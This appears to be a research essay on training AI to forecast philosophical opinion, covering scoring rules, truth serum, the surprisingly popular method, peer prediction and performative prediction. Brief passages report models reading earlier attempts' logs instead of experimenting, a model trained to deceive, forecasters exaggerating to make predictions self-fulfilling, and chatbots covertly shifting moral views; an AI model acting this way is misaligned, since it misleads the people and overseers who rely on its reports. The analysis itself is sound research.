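A model could also pass every historical test and still be wrong about later questions. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its answer at any time and never signals that it has finished. It may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer can't tell when it has. A model trained to imitate the computer's visible behaviour might settle on different answers if some of the computer's workings are hidden, and we would have no good way to find out.

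Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how we do both as we learn. Evaluation may be the easiest part for a model to learn. Proposing is harder because there are few examples, and the changes are hard to learn because they happen inside people's heads. A reward for forecasting opinion mainly trains evaluation. Dai worries that using a learned evaluator to search for the "best" arguments, without the other two parts, could be disastrous.

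The commenter who proposed testing models on unseen human reasoning wanted developers to keep improving a variety of models until they agreed with each other and with groups of people reasoning in protected conditions. Their answers could differ, and each would only have to find the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous. Dai replied that this could easily miss errors that nobody knew to test for, including failures by every model on whole classes of problems. Dai thought the approach much riskier than trying to understand philosophy as well as we understand mathematics, or letting a group of good thinkers work in safety without time pressure.

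Backtests can address part of this objection. A developer could give a model with a 1930 cutoff some puzzles about rational choice that philosophers first posed in the 1960s, and see whether it still forecasts well on an unfamiliar kind of problem. This would expose some of the failures Dai has in mind, but not failures on kinds of problem that nobody has thought of yet, which worry Dai most.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could work out how philosophy should be done before solving many particular problems. On this view, philosophers might notice that a few methods produced many of their solutions, and then find reasons to trust those methods on new problems. Dai thought their positions were close, but replied that a class of problems can be easier to understand than one hard problem within it.

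### Credit for being right early and against the majority

One way to reward insight is to give more credit to a model that anticipates a change before most philosophers do. Scoring forecasts from several dates against the same outcome, as Ye and colleagues did, does this without a special bonus. A model that gives positivism's decline a probability of 0.8 in 1935, 1945 and 1955 has a total penalty of 0.12, while one that gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has a total penalty of 0.93.

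Extra credit for disagreeing with the majority can easily train a model to exaggerate the chance that majority views will fall. Suppose the developer gives triple weight to questions on which the majority view later fell. A model that thinks a view has a 20% chance of falling would then do best by reporting 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%. The developer can avoid this by choosing the weights before looking at the outcomes, for instance by giving extra weight to every view that at least 80% of philosophers held at the time.

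Betting is another way to measure useful disagreement. Turtel and colleagues simulated one-share bets in which their model bought or sold whenever its forecast differed from the market price. It made $52 on the test questions, compared with $39 for o1, even though its forecasts were less accurate than the market's, so it had noticed some things the market missed. There was no market in philosophical opinion in 1935, but the developer could have the model bet against a persistence forecast instead. A profit wouldn't show philosophical insight, though, because a sociologist who noticed a demographic trend early would also make money.

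### Scoring the argument separately

The developer could instead reward the forecast and the argument separately. Turtel and colleagues did a simple version of this, with a penalty for leaving out an explanation and an optional bonus for a good one, mainly to stop the model from producing gibberish. For philosophy, judges would read the argument with the probability removed and without knowing which side later won, because they might otherwise prefer arguments for that side.

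This brings back the problem that judges can reward only what they recognise as good. Bentham's Bulldog describes a way around it: philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, then the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. A commenter on Forethought's page replied that this is not at all obvious. Two schools might also keep improving in their own ways without ever agreeing.

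A separate grade for arguments would have caught the sociologist in the Hume example, whose forecast rested on who could get a degree. But a clever sociologist would learn to write a good philosophical argument and still base its forecast on something else. To check for this, the developer could insert a serious flaw into the argument and ask the model to continue from there. If the forecast doesn't change, it probably didn't depend much on the argument.

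### Rediscovery tests

A rediscovery test checks whether a model can find a known idea without having read about it. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on knowledge through 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would count a model that succeeded as artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) also proposes judging AI by whether it can independently rediscover scientific breakthroughs.

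Models trained only on text from before 1900, such as GPT-1900, are still so weak that we would learn very little from their failure to discover relativity. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead use modern models and rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without their usual terminology, though a model may still recognise the puzzle. The British research agency ARIA (2026) has models work out the rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, models that could see the logs of previous attempts sometimes read those instead of doing experiments.

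Some philosophical problems suit such tests. A developer could give a model Ayer's 1946 criterion of meaning and ask whether it counts any nonsense as meaningful. A program or a logician could check any counterexample, including one that nobody had found before, and knowing about Ayer's career wouldn't help the model find one. This test rewards philosophical skill much more directly than a forecast does.

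Less formal discoveries are harder to use. Gettier's 1963 counterexamples to the justified-true-belief theory of knowledge would be a good test for talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, except that the text may include a similar example from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). In Russell's example, a man correctly believes that the last prime minister's name began with B, but only because he thinks it was Balfour, when it was really Campbell-Bannerman.

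Asking the model for a counterexample to a theory also suggests that there is one, when much of Gettier's achievement was to question a definition that few people were worried about. The developer should therefore mix in theories that have survived, and ask the model how likely each theory is to have a counterexample before asking it to find one. Even then, the test mostly rewards finding faults. It is hard to design a test for the question of what makes actions right, because nobody can say which later idea the model should have discovered.

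### Carl Shulman's plan

The researcher Carl Shulman would not use philosophical opinion as a reward. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would build several superintelligent AIs that follow different rules for forming beliefs. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, another on general principles, and a third might favor simple theories even when a more complicated one fits the data better. The developers would test the AIs in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where answers can be checked, and then ask philosophical questions of those whose rules worked best.

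A sociologist would gain little from these tests, since knowing what philosophers will say doesn't help anyone prove a theorem. The main objection is that good methods for checkable questions may be bad methods for philosophy. For example, preferring simple theories has worked well in physics, but morality may not be simple. Two AIs could also reason equally well about checkable questions but start from different moral intuitions, and we couldn't choose between them by testing them on physics, however much we tested.

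Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this could happen, but replies that superintelligent AIs would probably avoid some common human biases, such as ignoring the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. The post also suggests combining the views of several successful AIs, so that the oddities of any one set of rules matter less. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if this plan fails, it is hard to see what else could assure us that an AI's philosophical answers are right.

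A reader on Forethought's page objected that developers could do more than extrapolate from checkable fields. They could also consider how philosophy differs from those fields and adjust accordingly. One suggestion in the discussion that followed was to test the AIs on philosophical questions whose answers we are already confident about. The reader considered this an improvement but thought developers should also ask whether the AIs' basic rules of reasoning seem plausible in their own right.

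Historical opinion could further test Shulman's plan. Suppose ten sets of rules do equally well in mathematics and physics. The developer could give each set to a vintage model and see which sets help it find the flaws in old philosophical theories and forecast which theories would lose support. Choosing among ten sets of rules would also leave much less room for the sociologist's tricks than training would. The vintage models would have to be capable enough to follow the rules.

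## Scoring answers that no future date will settle

Philosophers may never agree about whether there are objective moral truths, so a developer could wait forever for an outcome on that question. Shulman's plan avoids this problem by testing AIs on other subjects. Another option is to ask many people or models the philosophical question and score each answer against the others.

Two methods for scoring answers that nobody can check ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how the rest of the group will answer. Bayesian truth serum is a payment rule designed to reward honest answers. The surprisingly popular method picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted, and its inventors argue that this answer is often correct even when the majority is wrong.

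### Paying people for honest answers

Drazen Prelec of MIT introduced Bayesian truth serum in 2004. A person who gives answer k receives

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where

- x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j
- yⱼ is this person's prediction of that share
- ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (multiply the n predictions together and take the nth root)
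- α is a positive number that sets how much the prediction counts
- ln is the natural logarithm, and Σⱼ adds up the results for all the possible answers.

The first part is positive if the person's answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part is zero if the person predicted every share exactly and negative otherwise. Like the Brier score, this part makes honest prediction the best strategy, but it uses logarithms instead of squares.

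The first part should encourage honesty for a less obvious reason, which is that people's own opinions are evidence of what others think. Suppose philosophers know that either 80% or 40% of the profession accepts a view, and think the two equally likely before considering their own opinion. Someone who accepts the view should then give the 80% figure a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3, and predict that 67% of the profession accepts it. Someone who rejects it should give the 80% figure a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4, and predict 50%.

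If everyone else is honest, the first part of the score works out like this:

| Answer given | Score if 80% accept the view | Score if 40% accept it | Expected by someone who accepts it | Expected by someone who rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I accept it" | +0.24 | −0.34 | +0.05 | −0.19 |
| "I reject it" | −0.59 | +0.34 | −0.28 | +0.11 |

Both kinds of philosopher expect to score best by answering honestly, even though they disagree about which answer will be surprisingly common.

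The proof needs strong assumptions. The group must be so large that one person's answer hardly changes the averages. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about how opinion might be distributed (a common prior), although the surveyor doesn't need to know them. People who give the same answer must also draw the same conclusion about everyone else's answers. Philosophers probably don't meet these conditions. Someone in a department full of Kantians will start with a different idea of how common Kantians are than someone who has never worked with one.

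The method can still work when the assumptions are only roughly true. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, and the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them. But the formula is hard to explain to the people it is supposed to motivate. Lehmann (2024), a review of such methods, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

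A developer would mainly use Bayesian truth serum to get candid answers from a panel of philosophers who might otherwise say what their colleagues expect. The method can't show whether those answers are right, because a philosopher who sincerely holds a mistaken view scores best by reporting it.

### How a minority answer can win

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to look for the correct answer. Its main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in that state. A minority know the capital is Harrisburg and expect most people to get it wrong. The people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual vote falls short of it. "No" is the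 surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

The general argument uses two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say yes in the world where Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% in the world where it is. People know these two figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, which is below the average prediction, so the rule picks "no". A majority vote would pick "yes" in both worlds.

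It might seem simpler to ask people how confident they are and give more weight to confident answers. Prelec and colleagues show that this can fail even if everyone reasons perfectly. They compare the Philadelphia question with one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their model, the two questions produce identical votes and identical levels of confidence:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
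|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The responses to the two questions differ only in the predictions, so any method that uses only votes and confidence would have to give both questions the same answer and could not get both right.

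This argument works only if the correct answer is more popular in the world where it is correct than in the world where it isn't. That is easy to accept for state capitals, since people in a world where Philadelphia was Pennsylvania's capital would learn that at school. For a claim such as "there are objective moral truths", philosophers would have to be less inclined to believe it if it were false. The case for a future-consensus target depends on a similar assumption about later opinion, so using present opinion instead doesn't remove the need for one.

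### Tests on capitals, skin lesions and football

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including questions about state capitals and general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of 20th-century artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, with 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge.

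The art results may be the most relevant to philosophy, because the majority was wrong for a reason that also applies to experts. Everyone knows that most artworks are cheap, so people hesitate to call an unfamiliar work expensive. An average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly valuing a $100,000 work at more than $30,000. A majority of the professionals got this right only 10% of the time, because the vote counted the same shared knowledge once for each voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by classifying a work as expensive when only about 25% of them did. Philosophers also share much background knowledge, such as the standard objections to a theory, and a poll counts those objections again for each person who has read them.

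However, some of the questions were unusually likely to mislead a majority. Each question about capitals named the state's largest city, which is often not the capital. The researchers chose the general knowledge questions so that the majority in a pilot study got about half of them wrong. Where majorities are usually right, the rule has fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce new ones.

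The rule has done less well at predicting events. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* applied it to predictions from people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about American football. The rule did worse than taking the most common prediction. In one game, only 22% of people picked the Cleveland Browns, but the group had predicted that 20% would, so the rule's answer was the Browns, who lost.

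Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested people's knowledge with a quiz instead of relying on how they rated themselves. This table shows the share of games or elections that each method predicted correctly, with the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight for comparison:

| Who made the predictions | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
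|---|---|---|---|
| Students, on football | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Students who did best on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Online workers, on US elections | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| Workers with a perfect score on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| A group with many keen basketball fans, on basketball | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

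The rule narrowly beat the majority in all three groups with demonstrated knowledge. It lost among ordinary students and among people who only believed they were experts. This makes sense, because the rule relies on some people knowing something that most others in the group don't. Without such people, the gap between votes and predictions is mostly noise.

The gains were small even among the experts, at most 3.5 elections out of 110. It is also hard to see how a quiz could identify the philosophers who know whether there are objective moral truths, since philosophers on both sides would pass a test of the arguments.

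Others have tried to improve the method. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* uses people's confidence and their predictions of others' forecasts to identify the better forecasters in a mixed group. Peker (2022) uses similar predictions to correct an average of expert probabilities when the experts share much of their information. Both would be worth trying on philosophers, but both still require somebody in the group to have good evidence.

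### Letting other forecasters or models stand in for the outcome

A developer can also reward forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed in 2021, forecasters earn more the closer they come to the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. If they expect the other group to work hard and reason well, their best strategy is to do the same. When the researchers tested this on questions that had outcomes, the forecasts were about as accurate as those made under the usual scoring.

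Self-resolving markets, which Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen described in 2023, apply a similar idea to people who forecast in turn. Each person sees the earlier forecasts before making their own. The market stops at a random point, and the organisers score the earlier forecasts by how close they were to a late forecast, made by someone who had the most information. In philosophy, this would reward a forecaster who spotted an argument that later participants found convincing, but also one who correctly guessed that they would repeat a popular mistake.

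Peer prediction methods score people by how their answers relate to other people's answers, and researchers have recently begun to use them on language models. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2025), Shengwei Xu, Yuxuan Lu and colleagues scored a model's review of an academic paper by how much it helped to predict what a human reviewer wrote about the same paper, so nobody had to decide which review was correct.

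Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen went further in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) by training on such a score. A small model tries to predict one large model's answer, first without seeing another large model's answer and then after seeing it. The more the other model's answer improves the prediction, the higher the reward it receives. This training restored most of the truthfulness of an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to deceive, even when the small model had only 135 million parameters. The small model could not have judged the answers itself, so the result is encouraging for questions that are too hard for human judges.

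The method works because informative answers to the same question tend to be related through the facts, but answers can also be related because the models were trained on the same text. If every model learned from its training text that Gettier refuted the justified-true-belief theory of knowledge, each one's answer would help to predict the others' whether or not Gettier was right. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a related limit. They had a model label examples so that each label was easy to predict from the rest, and these labels worked about as well as correct ones on several tasks. The approach failed when the "right" answer was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing led the model to sort poems that way. A philosophical distinction that nobody has drawn yet might be just as hard for a model to find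 by this method.

### What the rule picks in philosophy

*Surprising Popularity*, a 2017 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, pointed out that the surprisingly popular rule could apply to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. The data to try it on 30 philosophical questions already existed in the 2009 Metasurvey, which asked philosophers to guess how their colleagues would answer each PhilPapers question. We can therefore compare the average guess with the actual result. The figures below leave out people who took neither side.

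Philosophers guessed that 72.4% of their colleagues were physicalists, who think that the mind is physical, but the true figure was 67.6%. Because non-physicalism was more popular than expected, the rule picks it, although two-thirds of philosophers rejected it. Philosophers also guessed that 67.7% of their colleagues were subjectivists about aesthetic value when only 45.7% were, so the rule picks objectivism. A simple vote gives the same answer here, since objectivists were a narrow majority.

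On the figures Bourget and Chalmers published, the rule agrees with a simple vote on 23 of the 30 questions, picks a minority view on six, and ties on one. Four of the six minority picks depend on a gap of about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The other two, non-physicalism and rationalism, have sizeable gaps. Rationalism is the view that reason is a source of knowledge in its own right. Philosophers guessed that 33.5% of their colleagues held it, and 44.3% did.

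One reason for the agreement is that people who have no idea tend to guess an even split. Suppose 60% of philosophers accept a view, and the well-informed half of the profession guesses that 66% do. On those guesses alone, the view is less popular than expected, so the rule picks its rival. If the other half guesses 50%, the average guess falls to 58% and the rule picks the majority view. Prelec and colleagues recognise that such guesses push the result toward the majority, and regard this as fairly harmless because the rule then does no worse than a vote. But it also means that we can learn little from many of the 23 agreements.

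Comparing the rule's answers with specialists' views is a rough check on whether the rule tracks expertise, and the results are mixed. In the rule's favor, 56% of epistemologists who took a side were rationalists, compared with 42% of other philosophers who did. Specialists in aesthetics were also more likely than others to be objectivists. But the rule picks atheism and contextualism about knowledge claims, while most of the relevant specialists were theists and invariantists.

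We can also ask whether opinion later moved toward the rule's picks. The ten largest swings between 2009 and 2020 in comparable departments involve nine questions:

| Question | The rule's pick | Average guess in 2009 | Actual share in 2009 | Swing toward the pick by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge claims | Contextualism | 39.0% | 54.1% | +5.1 |
| A priori knowledge | It exists | 62.3% | 79.5% | +4.3 |
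| Free will | Compatibilism | 56.7% | 69.4% | +3.5 |
| Trolley problem | Switch | 70.5% | 89.9% | −3.1 |
| Aesthetic value | Objective | 32.3% | 54.3% | −3.4 |
| Truth | Correspondence (true claims match the facts) | 47.3% | 61.6% | −3.4 |
| Laws of nature | Non-Humean | 52.1% | 69.8% | −4.3 |
| Logic | Classical | 72.4% | 77.0% | −6.7 |
| Moral motivation | Tie | 54.0% (internalism) | 54.0% (internalism) | No pick |

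Opinion moved toward the pick on three questions and away from it on five. If the picks were unrelated to later opinion, three or fewer successes out of eight would occur about 36% of the time, so this isn't evidence that the rule points the wrong way. Questions with large swings could also be unrepresentative. We therefore looked at all 29 questions with comparable results, using the biggest gap in percentage points to choose the pick when there were three or more answers. Opinion moved toward the pick on 15 and away from it on 13, about what we would expect from tossing a coin, and the remaining question was the tie.

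A defender of the rule can fairly reply that it is meant to find true answers, and that philosophers may take much longer than eleven years to reach them. The result is a problem only for someone who thinks both that the rule finds true answers and that philosophers are moving steadily toward them, because opinion should then have drifted at least slightly toward the rule's picks. A developer who wants to predict opinion a decade ahead still has no reason to use the rule.

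A more basic doubt is whether philosophers' guesses contain the right kind of information. In the Philadelphia example, people who know the answer also know why others will get it wrong. Philosophers may instead guess from what they hear at conferences or from which articles are famous. They underestimated support for the analytic–synthetic distinction, perhaps because many of them had privately found good replies to Quine's attack and didn't realise that others had too, or perhaps because they overestimated how many people a famous article had persuaded. The rule picks the distinction in both cases, but only the first would be a reason to believe in it.

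Publishing survey results also weakens the method. If everyone learned the current percentages and guessed them exactly, no answer would be surprisingly popular, so the rule could not select one.

### When the whole profession is mistaken

Both methods fail when philosophers share a mistake. Suppose all philosophers have read the same bad argument for a false view, and it has persuaded 90% of them. Under Bayesian truth serum, those 90% score best by reporting that they accept the view. If philosophers also know how persuasive their colleagues find the argument, they predict 90% support. Actual support then about equals predicted support, so small random differences between the two decide the surprisingly popular rule's answer.

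The rule can even be consistently wrong. Suppose a misleading intuition makes philosophers more likely to accept a view if it is false, so that 60% accept it if it is false and 50% if it is true. Philosophers haven't noticed this, and their predictions of the view's support fall between the two figures. If the view is false, its 60% support is higher than predicted, so the rule picks it. If the view is true, its 50% support is lower than predicted, so the rule rejects it. Asking more philosophers would make the rule more likely to give the wrong answer.

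Prelec and colleagues accept that the best answer given the available evidence may be wrong if that evidence is "incomplete or misleading". They suggest asking which answer is more likely given current evidence. In philosophy, that question would be more modest and more reasonable, but asking it means giving up on finding truths that philosophers are not yet in a position to see.

The rule has a better chance when a few people on the panel know better. If 5% of a panel in 1750 had thought slavery wrong and the panel had expected only 2%, the rule would have picked the right answer against an overwhelming majority. But a panel of European philosophers would have included no enslaved people, and neither method can use evidence that nobody on the panel has. A developer could reduce this risk by inviting people with different training and experience, but not so many that most of the panel knows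 little about the subject. When that was true of the students who predicted football games, the rule did worse than a simple vote.

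## When the forecast changes the opinion it predicts

A published forecast about philosophy in 2056 could change what philosophers come to believe. A prediction that changes the outcome it is about is called a performative prediction. Suppose a respected AI announces today that most philosophers will eventually reject moral realism. Graduate students may pick other topics, departments may hire fewer realists, and people without a firm view may go along with the forecast. If realism then loses support, the AI gets a good score, even if the forecast was baseless and caused the decline. This problem doesn't arise when a model with a 1935 cutoff forecasts the philosophy of 1965, because nobody in 1965 could have read its forecasts.

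### Whether a public forecast can be accurate

Two papers from 1954 argued that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. One was by Herbert Simon, about election polls, and the other was Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*. For a philosophical view, the argument goes roughly as follows. Let R(f) be the share of philosophers who will accept the view if the published forecast is f. A forecast is accurate when R(f) = f.

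1. If the forecast is 0, the actual share can't be lower, so R(f) − f is zero or positive.
2. If the forecast is 1, the actual share can't be higher, so R(f) − f is zero or negative.
3. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in opinion, R(f) − f can't jump over zero. It must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast is accurate.

This shows that an accurate forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster would need to know R, including how many people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a model of an economy under uncertainty, an accurate forecast may not even exist unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

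The third step also fails if opinion jumps when the forecast crosses a threshold. If all philosophers rejected any view forecast to get at least half their support and accepted any other, every forecast would be wrong. A forecaster who published last year's result each year would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Real philosophers are less extreme, but some enjoy defending unpopular views.

### How a slight majority becomes unanimous

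The modern theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, which makes the default more likely. They write θ for the model's parameters, ℓ for its error on an outcome Z, and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes once people have reacted to the model. The performative risk is the model's average error on the outcomes that follow from its own use:

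PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes that followed its use would leave it unchanged. These can be different models, because a model can reduce its performative risk by making the outcomes easier to predict.

To see how this could work in philosophy, suppose that

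next year's share = 0.55 + b(f − 0.5)

where f is the published forecast and b measures how strongly people follow it. A forecast of an even split leaves the view with 55% support. Setting the share equal to f gives the self-confirming forecast, f = 0.5 + 0.05/(1 − b). If b is 0.6, this is 0.625. If b is 0.9, it is 1.0, so a slight majority becomes unanimous without anyone hearing a new argument.

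This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the developer retrains the model on the latest survey every year, and the model always predicts the previous year's share, starting at 55%. With b at 0.6, support rises to 58%, then 59.8%, and is within half a point of 62.5% after six years. With b at 0.9, it reaches 84% after ten years and 95% after twenty. Each year's forecast is off by only a few points, and the errors shrink, so the model appears to be improving.

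Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε is how far the outcomes can move when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ is a lower bound on the error function's curvature, and β is an upper bound on how quickly its slope changes. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so in this example the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

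Above that range, the first forecast can determine the result. If b is 1.2 and shares must stay between 0 and 1, the only self-confirming forecasts are 0, 0.25 and 1. With yearly retraining, a first forecast of 0.3 leads to unanimous acceptance, while one of 0.2 leads to unanimous rejection. In both cases, the developer would eventually see perfect accuracy.

A Brier score on yes-or-no questions also creates an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the question is whether most philosophers will accept a view, and the chance of a yes depends on the forecast by the same formula as the share did. With b at 0.6, the honest forecast is 0.625, which has an expected Brier score of about 0.23 (lower is better). Announcing 1.0 instead raises the chance to 0.85 and improves the expected score to 0.15, even though the forecast then overstates the chance.

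| Influence of the forecast (b) | Self-confirming forecast | Announcement with the best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (people react against it) | 0.533 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.571 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.625 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. A public forecast about philosophy may break that assumption. Training only on backtests at least gives a model no practice at exploiting its influence, because an exaggerated forecast in a backtest never changes the answer.

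### How easily AI changes people's opinions

Nobody knows the value of b for philosophers. Research on elections gives little guidance, because polls can move voters toward the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or toward the trailing party (the underdog effect). *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, reports that published studies disagree about how strong each effect is.

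There is much more evidence that conversations with AI change opinions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from overall well-being. The 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they relied on moral rules and by 0.98 in how much they relied on consequences, each in the direction of the version they had talked to. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are large, but people may partly have remembered what the AI said about those particular dilemmas.

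In a smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. The shifts were larger after two weeks than at first, and participants didn't realise the chatbot was trying to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions, so AI can probably out-argue even a profession skilled at arguing.

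Talking with an AI can change people's minds even when nobody has told it to persuade them. For *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six leading models, or chat about travel as a control. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects, so a second opinion from a different company's AI may not be very independent.

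AI can also influence people while they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, which changed both what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. One explanation is that people writing with an AI shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating and developing the AI's ideas, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) found. If many people start from the same AI's ideas, their writing may become more alike. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research in which Indian authors who wrote with AI described their own festivals and foods in more generic or exoticised terms.

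These experiments tested arguments, conversations or writing suggestions. None tested the effect of telling people only that an AI expected a view to win, so they don't measure b. But they make it hard to assume b is zero, since an AI that publishes forecasts would usually give reasons too.

### When the AI learns from the people it influences

Like *ProgressGym*'s Coevolve task, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* examines what happens when an AI and people influence each other. In its mathematical model, people estimate a quantity from their own noisy observations. An AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own belief, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on again.

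Suppose the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, and there are n people. If nλ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group almost surely fails to converge on the truth, however many observations it makes. Weights just above 0.1 are enough to prevent convergence with 100 people, and weights just above 0.011 would be enough with the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the 2020 PhilPapers survey. These thresholds shouldn't be taken literally, because real people probably give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, and the model leaves out fact-checking and conversations between people.

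The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with different opinions on four topics from an online debate forum. After repeatedly consulting an "authority" that summarised the group's own views, the copies converged near one end of the opinion scale on every topic. This may be partly because the model tends to follow an authority.

The real-world evidence is less clear. In 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT over a year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward at each of three model updates, by the study's main measure. But over the whole period, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures of diversity pointed downward after updates, though only two were statistically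 significant. Something else that changed at the same times could explain these results.

### Philosophers already use AI

Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran an AI detector on nearly 12,000 philosophy papers published from 2021 to 2026. Noichl set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of the material from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predates ChatGPT. By 2026 the flagged share had risen to about 12%. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, reports an analysis that found AI writing in 1.3% of American philosophy dissertations from 2024, 7.8% from 2025, and 11.1% of those examined so far from 2026.

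These figures don't separate philosophers who asked an AI what to think from those who asked it to fix their grammar. There is even some evidence of resistance. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study of 16 philosophers in which participants drew sharper limits around what they considered genuine philosophical thinking as they became more familiar with AI.

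AI could still affect measured opinion without changing any philosopher's mind. Some referees have used AI to write their reports, according to Weinberg's *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026), and those reports help decide which arguments appear in print. A developer who uses journal articles to label philosophical opinion would then be partly measuring the preferences of language models. Training a new model to predict those labels would partly reward it for agreeing with the old models.

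### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to train only on opinion from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The decline of positivism and the results of both PhilPapers surveys qualify, and no AI could have caused them. But the amount of such data is fixed, and little of it covers newer questions such as how to treat conscious AI. A model trained this way could also still influence people once they start consulting it, so in any later test of its live forecasts, the forecasts could have changed the opinions they predicted.

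A developer could instead ask the model what philosophers would think if its forecast stayed secret. In the numerical example, if we treat a secret forecast as having the same effect as a forecast of an even split, the right answer is 0.55 whatever b is. This removes the reward for starting a bandwagon. However, once somebody publishes the forecast, nobody can observe what philosophers would have thought without it, so there is no outcome to score, as with agreement at the end of inquiry.

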